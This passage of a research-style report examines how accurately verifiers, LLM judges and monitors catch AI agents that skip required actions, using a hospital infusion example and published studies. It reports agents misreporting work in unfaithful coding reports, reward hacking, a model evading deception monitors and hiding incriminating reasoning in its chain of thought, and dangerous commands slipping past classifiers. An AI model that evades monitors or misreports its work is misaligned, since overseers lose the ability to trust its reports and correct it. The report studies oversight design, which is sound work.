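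LLM judges then score each run against the extracted rules, even where code could check them. For one airline task, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about messages and 36 about the order of actions. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of these 104 rules, and its errors were independent, about 65% of faultless runs would contain at least one false alarm.

AgentPex examined 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found a violation in 48 of them (83%). That rate is a poor measure of skipped checks, because the model committed one minor violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, in 128 of its 140 runs. Omissions were less common. AgentPex reported 11 cases in which an agent did a sum without the required calculator and 7 in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying the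 customer.

The scores for rules about messages separated failed tasks from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.68. This measures how well rule-breaking predicts task failure, not how often the judges were wrong about whether a rule was broken.

Extraction can also add requirements. In one run, an agent cancelled two flights correctly, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step from the plan the model had predicted for the task. That step may be good practice, but someone who knows the policy should decide whether it is required before a verifier counts skipping it as an omission. The same person could mark which rules a program can test without a judge. These include the rule against writing a message and calling a tool together, and the rule that an agent must verify a customer before changing an account, provided that verification leaves a record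 the agent cannot write.

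## Error rates of monitors in deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers passed each run to the verifier and recorded its verdict. In a deployed system, other software has to receive the verdict and act on it, for example by holding the infusion, and this step can fail even when the verifier is right. Deployed runs also come without labels. Nurses look into the alarms, so the ward learns which were false, but normally nobody investigates the passes. An operator can therefore measure positive predictive value during normal work, but measuring sensitivity requires a separate audit of runs that raised no alarm.

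### A judge whose verdicts never reached the gate

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did such an audit of an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions, but may place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program generated each test conversation by combining a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, with a language, a type of customer and a length of five to nine customer turns.

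An LLM judge scored each conversation, or "round", as pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A ledger stored every case that failed a criterion. Separately, a gate issued an overall pass or fail verdict, and only that verdict could block anything.

To establish the ground truth, an analyst read the full transcripts and tool calls and counted a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred across several rounds, scenarios or languages. In a batch of 31 rounds, the review found nine patterns, and the automatic system had captured two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 rounds, the review confirmed 23 defects, but the gate failed no rounds, so its recall was 0%, with an upper limit of about 14%. A third batch of 160 rounds produced 147 suspected issues, and a second review stage, designed to refute each one,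 confirmed 85 and rejected 22. That batch added 14 patterns, including several faults that the developers had already fixed once.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both recall figures, 22% and 0%, to the gate. But by their numbering, the 31 rounds are the first 31 of the 100 in which the gate failed nothing. The two captured patterns must therefore have come from the judge's ledger, so 22% is the judge's recall and 0% is the gate's.

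The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other systems. The researchers' company runs the agent, a single analyst reviewed the 100-round batch, and the generator favoured the long, interrupted conversations that the gate handles worst. But these limits do not affect the explanation for the 0%, which rests on the program's code and logs. The next table covers the judge's notes from 220 rounds, all of which the gate passed. The judge wrote a note on 125 of them (57%), and the researchers sorted the notes by keyword.

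| What the note describes | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Gate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step or another guardrail | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

### Unseen, unclassified and unconnected faults

A skipped confirmation can block an order only if the judge notices it, records it as a failure of the right kind, and the gate acts on that record. The sensitivity of the whole system is therefore a product:

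System sensitivity = share of omissions noticed × share of those recorded correctly × share of those the gate acts on

For the ordering agent, the last factor was zero by construction because the gate never read the judge's scores. The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no response, or broke a hard-coded assertion, so a better judge would not have changed any result. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, and the agent had not replied in any of them. The gate passed all 144 other rounds in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality. One test run with a forced failing score would have shown that the gate did not use the scores.

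The judge's three criteria also did not cover most of what it detected. None of them covers the 15 of 30 patterns in the human review that concerned the state of the order, guardrails, recovery after an interruption, or safety. The judge put 113 of its 114 notes about the confirmation step or the cart under brand voice. If an engineer connected the gate to the brand-voice score, the gate would block those rounds, but reviewers could not tell from the score whether the agent had skipped a confirmation or written an off-brand greeting.

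The judge probably missed some faults entirely. In one scenario, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order. The proposal being confirmed is three turns old, so a judge that scores the last reply cannot detect whether the agent has since lost it or changed the price. Zhang and colleagues rated the judge's chance of catching such faults as close to zero, though this is not a measured rate.

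The study concludes that the judge often sees the defect and that the missing categories and the missing connection cause most of the misses. The second claim is well supported for the gate, but the first is not, because the study does not match the judge's notes to confirmed defects and another of its results suggests that many notes were wrong. Two annotators read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 rounds and the other 9, with 8 in common, so at least one annotator saw a defect in only 16 rounds (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds. If the 220 rounds had visible defects at about the same rate as these 80, at least 65% of its notes would be false alarms.

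That estimate is rough because 80 rounds is a small sample and the annotators missed defects too, each finding some that the other did not. Even so, if the notes had triggered the gate directly, it would have blocked more than half of all conversations. Before connecting the two, the company would need to measure the judge's false-alarm rate, which the study does not establish.

### The confirmation step as a required action

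To count skipped confirmations, an evaluator first needs to define them. Before placing each order, the agent must have the customer's agreement to the current cart and total, given after the last change. An order placed without that agreement counts as a skipped confirmation.

The study's confirmation defects also include cases where the customer clearly confirms but the agent does not place the order. This is a serious failure, but a verifier of confirmations should pass it because the agent did not skip the confirmation. The 105 notes in the table are therefore not a count of skipped confirmations, even if they are all accurate.

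Code can test whether the customer sent a message between the last change to the cart and each order call, but deciding whether that message confirmed the order can take judgement. One generated customer asks whether anything has changed and adds, "if it's all good, confirm the order." If the price has changed since the last proposal, an evaluator has to decide whether that conditional agreement is enough.

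Another customer mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The confirmation is explicit, so a confirmation verifier should not raise an alarm. The risk is that the agent skips a second required action, comparing the new allergy with the items already in the cart, which needs a separate check.

### What a silent gate leaves open

The ordering gate would mark none of 10,000 orders as failed, whether the agent skipped the confirmation in 2,000 of them or in none. As explained earlier, the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot estimate the true skip rate from this result.

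Even a gate that misses most skipped confirmations would narrow the range of possible omission rates. If a gate caught 22% of them and raised no alarm in 100 independent orders, the omission rate would be below about 13%, with 95% confidence. A gate that caught none would leave the upper bound at 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the true defect rate if a gate with a recall of about 20% marked 10% of rounds as failures. They get 29% to 56% and conclude that the gate would undercount defects by a factor of three to six. They assume a specificity between 0.95 and 1, which they had not measured. At a specificity of 0.90, their formula gives a defect rate of zero, because false alarms alone would account for every failure. The 10% failure rate could therefore be far below or far above the true defect rate.

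Another problem, which they acknowledge, is that their recall counts patterns, whereas the formula needs the share of individual cases caught. If one catch is enough to capture a pattern, a judge that catches only 5% of cases has a 40% chance of capturing a pattern that occurs ten times. Recall per pattern can then be much higher than recall per case, and the ward needs recall per case to know how many skipped dose checks get through.

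### OpenAI's monitors for deception

Developers of language models run monitors on far larger samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and flags deception. The card defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. This definition would cover an infusion agent that claims a dose check it never made, but not one that skips the check and does not mention it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds a figure for GPT-5.2.

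| What the monitor read | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 responses in conversations representative of production | 4.8% | – | – |
| Responses of a near-final gpt-5-thinking in such conversations | 2.1% | – | – |
| Internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations | – | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking in large samples of pre-release test traffic | 1.6% | – | – |

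The precision and recall come from a different population than the flag rates, and the card does not state what share of the internal set was deceptive. OpenAI presents 1.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.2 was deceptive, but it is the share that the monitors flagged. It includes overconfidence and invented citations as well as false claims about which tools the model ran, so the share involving work the model did not perform is smaller.

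In the GPT-5 comparison, one category of flags covered cases where the system prompt required the model to cite sources and the model decided not to. This was the only category measured in which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Those cases count as excused rather than as omissions.

### Whether the 81% would hold at the deployed base rate

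By Bayes' rule, the false-alarm rate implied by the stated precision and recall depends on how much of the test set was deceptive. If half of OpenAI's internal set was deceptive, the false-alarm rate on it was about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of ordinary responses, but it flagged only 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. Either deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the internal set, or the honest conversations in it were harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate on gpt-5-thinking's traffic was no more than about 2.1%.

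Below that limit, precision can vary widely. The next table assumes that the 84% recall held in deployment and that both models had the same false-alarm rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | o3: responses that are deceptive | o3: alarms that are real | gpt-5-thinking: responses that are deceptive | gpt-5-thinking: alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5.3% | 92% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 53% |
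| 2% | 3.4% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |

The stated precision would hold for gpt-5-thinking only if the monitor wrongly flagged about 4 in 1,000 honest responses. At 10 in 1,000, nearly half of its alarms on gpt-5-thinking would be false, while about 80% of its alarms on o3 would still be correct. Because gpt-5-thinking deceives less often than o3 in every row, OpenAI's claim of an improvement doesn't depend on the precision, but it does require the monitor to have similar error rates on both models.

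OpenAI could estimate the precision to within about 10 percentage points by having people label 100 randomly chosen flagged responses. Recall is harder to estimate. With 2% of responses deceptive and 84% of those flagged, only about 3 in every 1,000 unflagged responses are deceptive, so a reader would have to check thousands of them to find enough deceptive ones for a useful estimate.

### Flag counts for newer models

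The 84% may also be out of date, because it depends on what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor detected misbehaviour less well in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5 on a test for scheming. Researchers traced many of the monitor's errors to a difference in definitions. The monitor flagged suspicious reasoning in general, while the grader that supplied the labels checked for one particular failure. For example, when the model tried something improper and then admitted it, the grader could count a failure that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI warns that the measured sensitivity rests on relatively few positive cases, and it will leave this test out of future cards until it fixes the mismatch.

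OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools.

Astra would receive half as many flags if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught half as large a share. The overview gives some reason to consider the second possibility, because Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage tasks.

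Those findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Separate alignment evaluations also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope, so a real improvement is likely. Its size is uncertain without a recall figure for each model to accompany the flag counts. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent faces the same uncertainty if the number of alarms suddenly falls.

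### Behaviours counted per 100,000 turns

Some misbehaviours are so rare that OpenAI counts them per 100,000 turns. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast these rates before a model's release. They take real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and use GPT-5 Thinking to label each kind of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the same graders label the new model's real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

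The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast rates and the rates measured after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting how training scores a model) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Tests of a verifier of required actions could have the same problem, because an agent may skip a check only when the real tool is slow or returns something unexpected.

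The same graders produced both the forecast and the measurement, so agreement between the two does not validate the graders. If the graders missed half of all cases, both rates would be half as high as they should be and would still agree. Williams and colleagues describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

At 35.2 flags per 100,000 turns, at least half of the flags are real only if the graders wrongly flag no more than about 18 in 100,000 harmless turns. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 17,000 labelled harmless turns with no false alarms. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, it would take about 350,000. Reading the flagged turns is much easier, but again leaves the missed cases uncounted.

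### Checking coding agents' reports against their records

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give error rates and a base rate from the same population. They sampled coding agents' reports to developers from real sessions on public software projects. In 162 of 435 reports (37%), at least one claim about the work was false or went beyond what the records supported. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of the session. They tested it on saved sessions, not as a live monitor, and compared it with simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims.

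| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision on the sample | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2.2% | 91% | 67% | 28% |
| Plain request | 60% | 4.2% | 79% | 43% | 13% |

The first three columns come from 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The published rates imply that about 20% of those claims were unfaithful. The last two columns show results for lower base rates, calculated with Bayes' rule.

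Each report contained about six scored claims, so if errors were independent, FaithDetector would flag about 12% of reports that contained no unfaithful claims.

The 37% is not the share of reports that hide a skipped action. In a separate collection of 339 problematic claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them, 13 (4%) misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, and 21 (6%) misstated the result of a check. Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69%. Many of these agents had done real work and run real tests, but the tests did not establish what the agents claimed.

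In some cases, a check passes but applies to the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for the older version, and the new one had not started. A verifier that looked only for a successful health check would have passed the run. To catch this error, a verifier also needs to compare the version in the result with the version the agent was supposed to deploy.

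The test was somewhat easier than live monitoring would be, because Yang and colleagues left out claims they could not settle from the records. A deployed detector must either judge those claims or abstain. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make its error rates look too low.

Even where the records were clear, the false-alarm rate depended on how much proof the annotators required. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, so FaithDetector's flag counted as a false alarm. It would have been correct if the annotators had required the agent to confirm that the file existed.

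## What the error rates mean for human review

At a 1% base rate, the ward's verifier raises 590 alarms in 10,000 runs, and 95 of them are real. If a nurse spends four minutes on each alarm, the review takes 39 hours, or about 25 minutes for every omission found. In general:

Review time per real omission = time per alarm / positive predictive value

The table applies this to the lenient and strict settings used earlier.

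| Base rate | Setting | Alarms in 10,000 runs | Review time | Real omissions among them | Time per real omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | lenient | 2,300 | 153 hours | 1,900 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | lenient | 590 | 39 hours | 95 | 25 minutes |
| 1% | strict | about 130 | 9 hours | 80 | 6.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | lenient | 509 | 34 hours | 9.5 | 3.6 hours |

The average review time per omission found understates the time needed to find the last few. At a 1% base rate, moving from the strict to the lenient setting finds 15 more real omissions and adds 31 hours of review, or about two hours per additional omission.

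All of this assumes that the nurse recognises every real omission. Suppose nurses recognise 90% of the real omissions in the strict setting's short queue, or 72 omissions. The lenient setting's queue is more than four times as long, and 84% of its alarms are false. The lenient setting finds more omissions only if nurses still recognise at least 76% of the real ones in that queue.

### The low-prevalence effect

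People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a visual search experiment, people look at a display and say whether it contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

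Training does not remove the prevalence effect, which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found in people who had just learned to screen bags, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. People may miss the rarest items much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

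The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital breast-screening service. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the service's caseload, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers near 1% (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Fourteen radiologists read them as ordinary cases and missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The researchers acknowledge that prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study.

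*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (they raised their threshold), but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other items. The average shift in threshold was 1.8 standard deviations, but shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be lower.

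Under the cost rule, the threshold should also be higher for rarer targets, but the one people adopt can be too high when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses, based on an experiment with 60 people.

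The ward's nurse reads only the queue of alarms, where the verifier has raised the prevalence of omissions from 1% of all runs to 16%, slightly above the middle condition in the 2005 experiment. Omissions are much rarer for someone who audits passes, since only 0.05% of passes hide one. If that auditor recognised only 27% of omissions, like the players of the screening game, an audit of 300 passes that found none would put an upper bound of 3.7%, instead of 1%, on the share of passes that hide an omission.

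Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more inclined to answer "absent" when they learned after every display whether they had been right. A nurse who checks each alarm and finds that five out of six are false gets this kind of feedback all day.

One of the few effective remedies uses feedback to the opposite effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either as a block in the middle or as known targets scattered through the task, raised detection in the original 250 displays and left false alarms below about 2%. The benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones, so planted runs on the ward would need to include outdated doses and wrong patients as well as missing calls.

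### Medication alerts

Hospitals have long used software that checks prescriptions for problems such as an allergy or an excessive dose and shows the physician an alert, which the physician can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that physicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts overall and 82% to 97% of dose alerts. Reviewers who later read the records judged 44% to 89% of the dose overrides appropriate.

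Reviewers can override most of the alerts they should follow even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In one of the reviewed studies, physicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate overrides made up 10.4% of all dose alerts. Physicians followed only 7% of alerts, so even if they were right every time they did, they overrode at least about 60% of the alerts they should have followed.

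The quality of the alerts explains part of this behaviour. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* covers a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders. The researchers examined 382 alerts and found that 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share for all alerts was probably higher.

But physicians also dismiss alerts that deserve attention. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and that only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) were appropriate. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. They may have become used to dismissing the alerts, but the difference may also reflect the patients they treated.

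The nurse who receives an alarm about the infusion agent has an advantage over a physician who sees a dose alert, because the physician has already decided on the dose and the nurse has no decision of her own to defend. But both receive many false alarms and can override any alarm with one click.

### People who review the work of AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the provided tests but broke a written requirement. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 silent-defect tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

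A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so rarity cannot be the main reason for these misses. Participants mostly ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Those who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. A recent visible failure may also have made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved just six people.

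A far larger test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the decision to replace human approval of a coding agent's commands with an automatic classifier. In the study, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt in which the research vendor had substituted a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

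The study is limited evidence about ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this study, so the comparison covers only one of the two errors.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless. But they reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not approve everything out of habit. A ward that wants careful judgement from nurses may do better to ask for it a few times per shift, on questions they can answer from the information on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 cases where the approval prompt gave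 the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effects.

A better interface does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

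None of these studies varied the share of faulty runs while keeping everything else the same, so nobody has measured the low-prevalence effect in people who review agents. The decline within Anthropic's sessions is consistent with that effect, but also with boredom. The visual-search results probably apply best to auditors who scan long logs for a missing entry, and less well to a nurse whose alarm shows the patient, the dose and the missing call, because she knows where to look.

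Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens if reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer could do 50 reviews before tiring and there were 125 actions, all deliberately hard to judge, sending every action for review let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of the actions let 22% through. There is an optimal share of actions to review because the simulation assumes fatigue, as Turan says, and that share would be different for real reviewers.

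### A second check on the alarms

A ward can shorten the queue by having a second verifier check each alarm before a nurse sees it. Suppose the second verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Of the 95 real alarms, it confirms 85.5 on average. Of the 495 false ones, it confirms about 25. The nurse receives 110 alarms instead of 590, 78% of them are real, and the review takes about 7 hours. The price is a lower overall sensitivity:

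Overall sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Together the two verifiers miss 14.5 omissions in 10,000 runs, up from 5.

This calculation assumes that the two verifiers make independent errors. If they tend to make errors on the same cases, both results change. At the extreme, the second verifier wrongly flags exactly the same performed checks as the first and also misses all 5 omissions that the first one missed.

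| Errors of the two verifiers | Real alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Confirmed alarms that are real | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 85.5 | 25 | 78% | 0.855 |
| halfway | 88 | 260 | 25% | 0.88 |
| complete overlap | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.90 |

Overall sensitivity rises as the two verifiers' errors overlap, because some of the omissions the second verifier would miss have already been missed by the first and never reach it. This gain matters little, because the second check was meant to remove false alarms and no longer does.

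When a second verifier checks the first one's passes for missed omissions, shared blind spots reduce the number it finds. Together the two would catch 99.5% of omissions if their errors were independent, but only 95%, the same as the first alone, if the second missed every omission the first did.

In Anthropic's published counts, the dangerous commands that a classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Human testers blocked 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent.

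Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a deployed two-stage check. The first stage is fast, outputs yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. The second stage re-examines only what the first flags, using the same model with instructions to reason carefully.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
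| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

By these figures, the second stage confirmed about 89% of the justified flags and removed about 95% of the false ones, almost the same as in the ward example. These rates were measured on cases that the first stage had flagged, so they already include the effect of any errors the two stages share. They are the right rates to measure because a second verifier tested on ordinary runs may do much worse on the confusing ones that reach it. With only 52 unauthorised actions, the miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

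When the second stage is a person, seeing the first verdict can lead them to repeat its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top answers helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong, and people adopted wrong answers more often than not. A nurse should therefore check the tool's log and form a view before she reads the verifier's explanation.

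Adding reviewers also has limits. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look can find them, but they miss hard-to-see targets repeatedly. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling labellers' judgements generally reduced errors, except where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of omissions, a majority vote misses 65%.

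### Choosing the response to an alarm

An alarm can stop the infusion, send the agent back to do the check, put the run in a queue for a nurse, or only add an entry to a log. The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on this choice. The cost rule becomes simple if the response costs the same for real and false alarms:

Respond when the probability of an omission > cost of the response / harm it prevents

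Suppose a skipped dose check does as much harm, on average, as losing 100 minutes of a nurse's time. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Response | Cost per alarm | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the infusion until a nurse arrives | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | 20% |
| Agent does the check before delivery | 6 seconds | 100 minutes | 0.1% |
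| Nurse reviews the run after delivery | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | 8% |
| Log the alarm | almost nothing | none directly | – |

At a 1% base rate, 16% of the lenient setting's alarms are real, which is enough to justify sending the agent back or reviewing the run, but not blocking the infusion. Of the alarms that remain after the independent second check, 78% are real, which is enough to justify blocking. Logging alone prevents no harm, but the ward needs the log to estimate how often the agent skips checks.

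Many false alarms are acceptable when the response is to send the agent back, because the agent only repeats a check it has already done and the infusion starts a few seconds late. Anthropic's classifier similarly returns a denial to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another approach. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 classified actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false denial if errors were independent, which would be intolerable if each denial ended the session.

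This works only if the action can be repeated without harm. An agent can safely compare doses again, but a second refund pays the customer twice. The agent may also try again without doing the check. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching each omission, independently of the others, it would let through at least one of three such attempts 14% of the time. Anthropic's system calls a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

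Developers also match the level of human involvement to the risk of the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user confirms actions with real consequences, watches the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and cannot delegate some high-risk tasks.

### Making the tool refuse

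The ward could also prevent unchecked doses by programming the pump not to start until the dose-limit service has recorded a successful check for the same patient, drug and dose.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* tests such a rule on a demonstration banking agent that needed verified authorisation before opening sensitive records. The agent already had a correct authorisation check, but it covered only deposit accounts. Developers had later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to the check. On 72 synthetic prompts, stronger instructions reduced violations from 8% to 6%, while a rule applied to every service reduced them to zero without blocking legitimate requests. The main risk is a route that bypasses the rule, so the ward would need to list every way to start a pump.

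In the same test, customers pressed the agent with unverified claims of authority, a second problem that code could not solve. A classifier stopped all the observed violations, but the agent still handled 27% of legitimate requests wrongly, for instance by refusing them. Enforcement is therefore most useful where the tool's own records show whether someone has met the condition.

Preventing omissions also lowers the share of alarms that are real. If the pump's rule prevents 90 of the 100 omissions in 10,000 runs, the base rate falls to 0.1%. A verifier with the same error rates then raises 509 alarms, of which only 2% are real. The ward is much safer, but its nurses would spend almost as long on alarms as before and find a tenth as many omissions. The strict setting would reduce the alarms to 58, about 14% of them real. The ward could do better by running the verifier only on pumps and emergency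 procedures that the rule does not cover.

If a rule requires only a record of a dose check, an agent can comply without making sure the dose is safe. It might enter a patient weight that makes the dose acceptable, or call the dose-checking service and ignore a warning. Either run would contain a dose check, so both the pump and a simple verifier would pass it. Both workarounds are harder if the service reads the weight from the hospital's records and the pump accepts only a recent result that permits the dose.

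People also complete required checks without giving them any thought. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If a pump requires a nurse's confirmation before every infusion, nurses may confirm without thinking. The pump also needs an emergency override for when the dose-limit service is down, and the ward should review every use of the override.

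### Ranking runs and auditing passes

A reviewer with limited time only needs to know which runs to read first, whereas a gate has to decide about every run. Suppose a nurse has ten hours, enough for 150 reviews. If she reviews the lenient setting's alarms in the order they arrive, she will find about 24 real omissions. If she reviews them from the highest score down, she will find about 81, because the top 130 are the alarms the strict setting would have raised.

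Ranking also requires less of the verifier, because its scores need not be accurate probabilities as long as they put omissions above performed checks. Even with the monitor tested on SILENT-Bench, which is a poor gate when failures are rare, people could cover 63% of the failures at a 1% failure rate by reading the top 10.5% of runs. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can differ considerably in how much review they require. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

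Ranking runs for later review cannot replace a gate where the harm is immediate, because a review after the infusion comes too late to prevent it. A fixed number of reviews also hides a sudden rise in omissions. If the agent began to omit 20% of its 10,000 checks, 150 reviews could find at most 150 of the 2,000 omissions. The ward should track the share of reviewed runs that contain an omission, and add reviewers or stop the agent if that share jumps.

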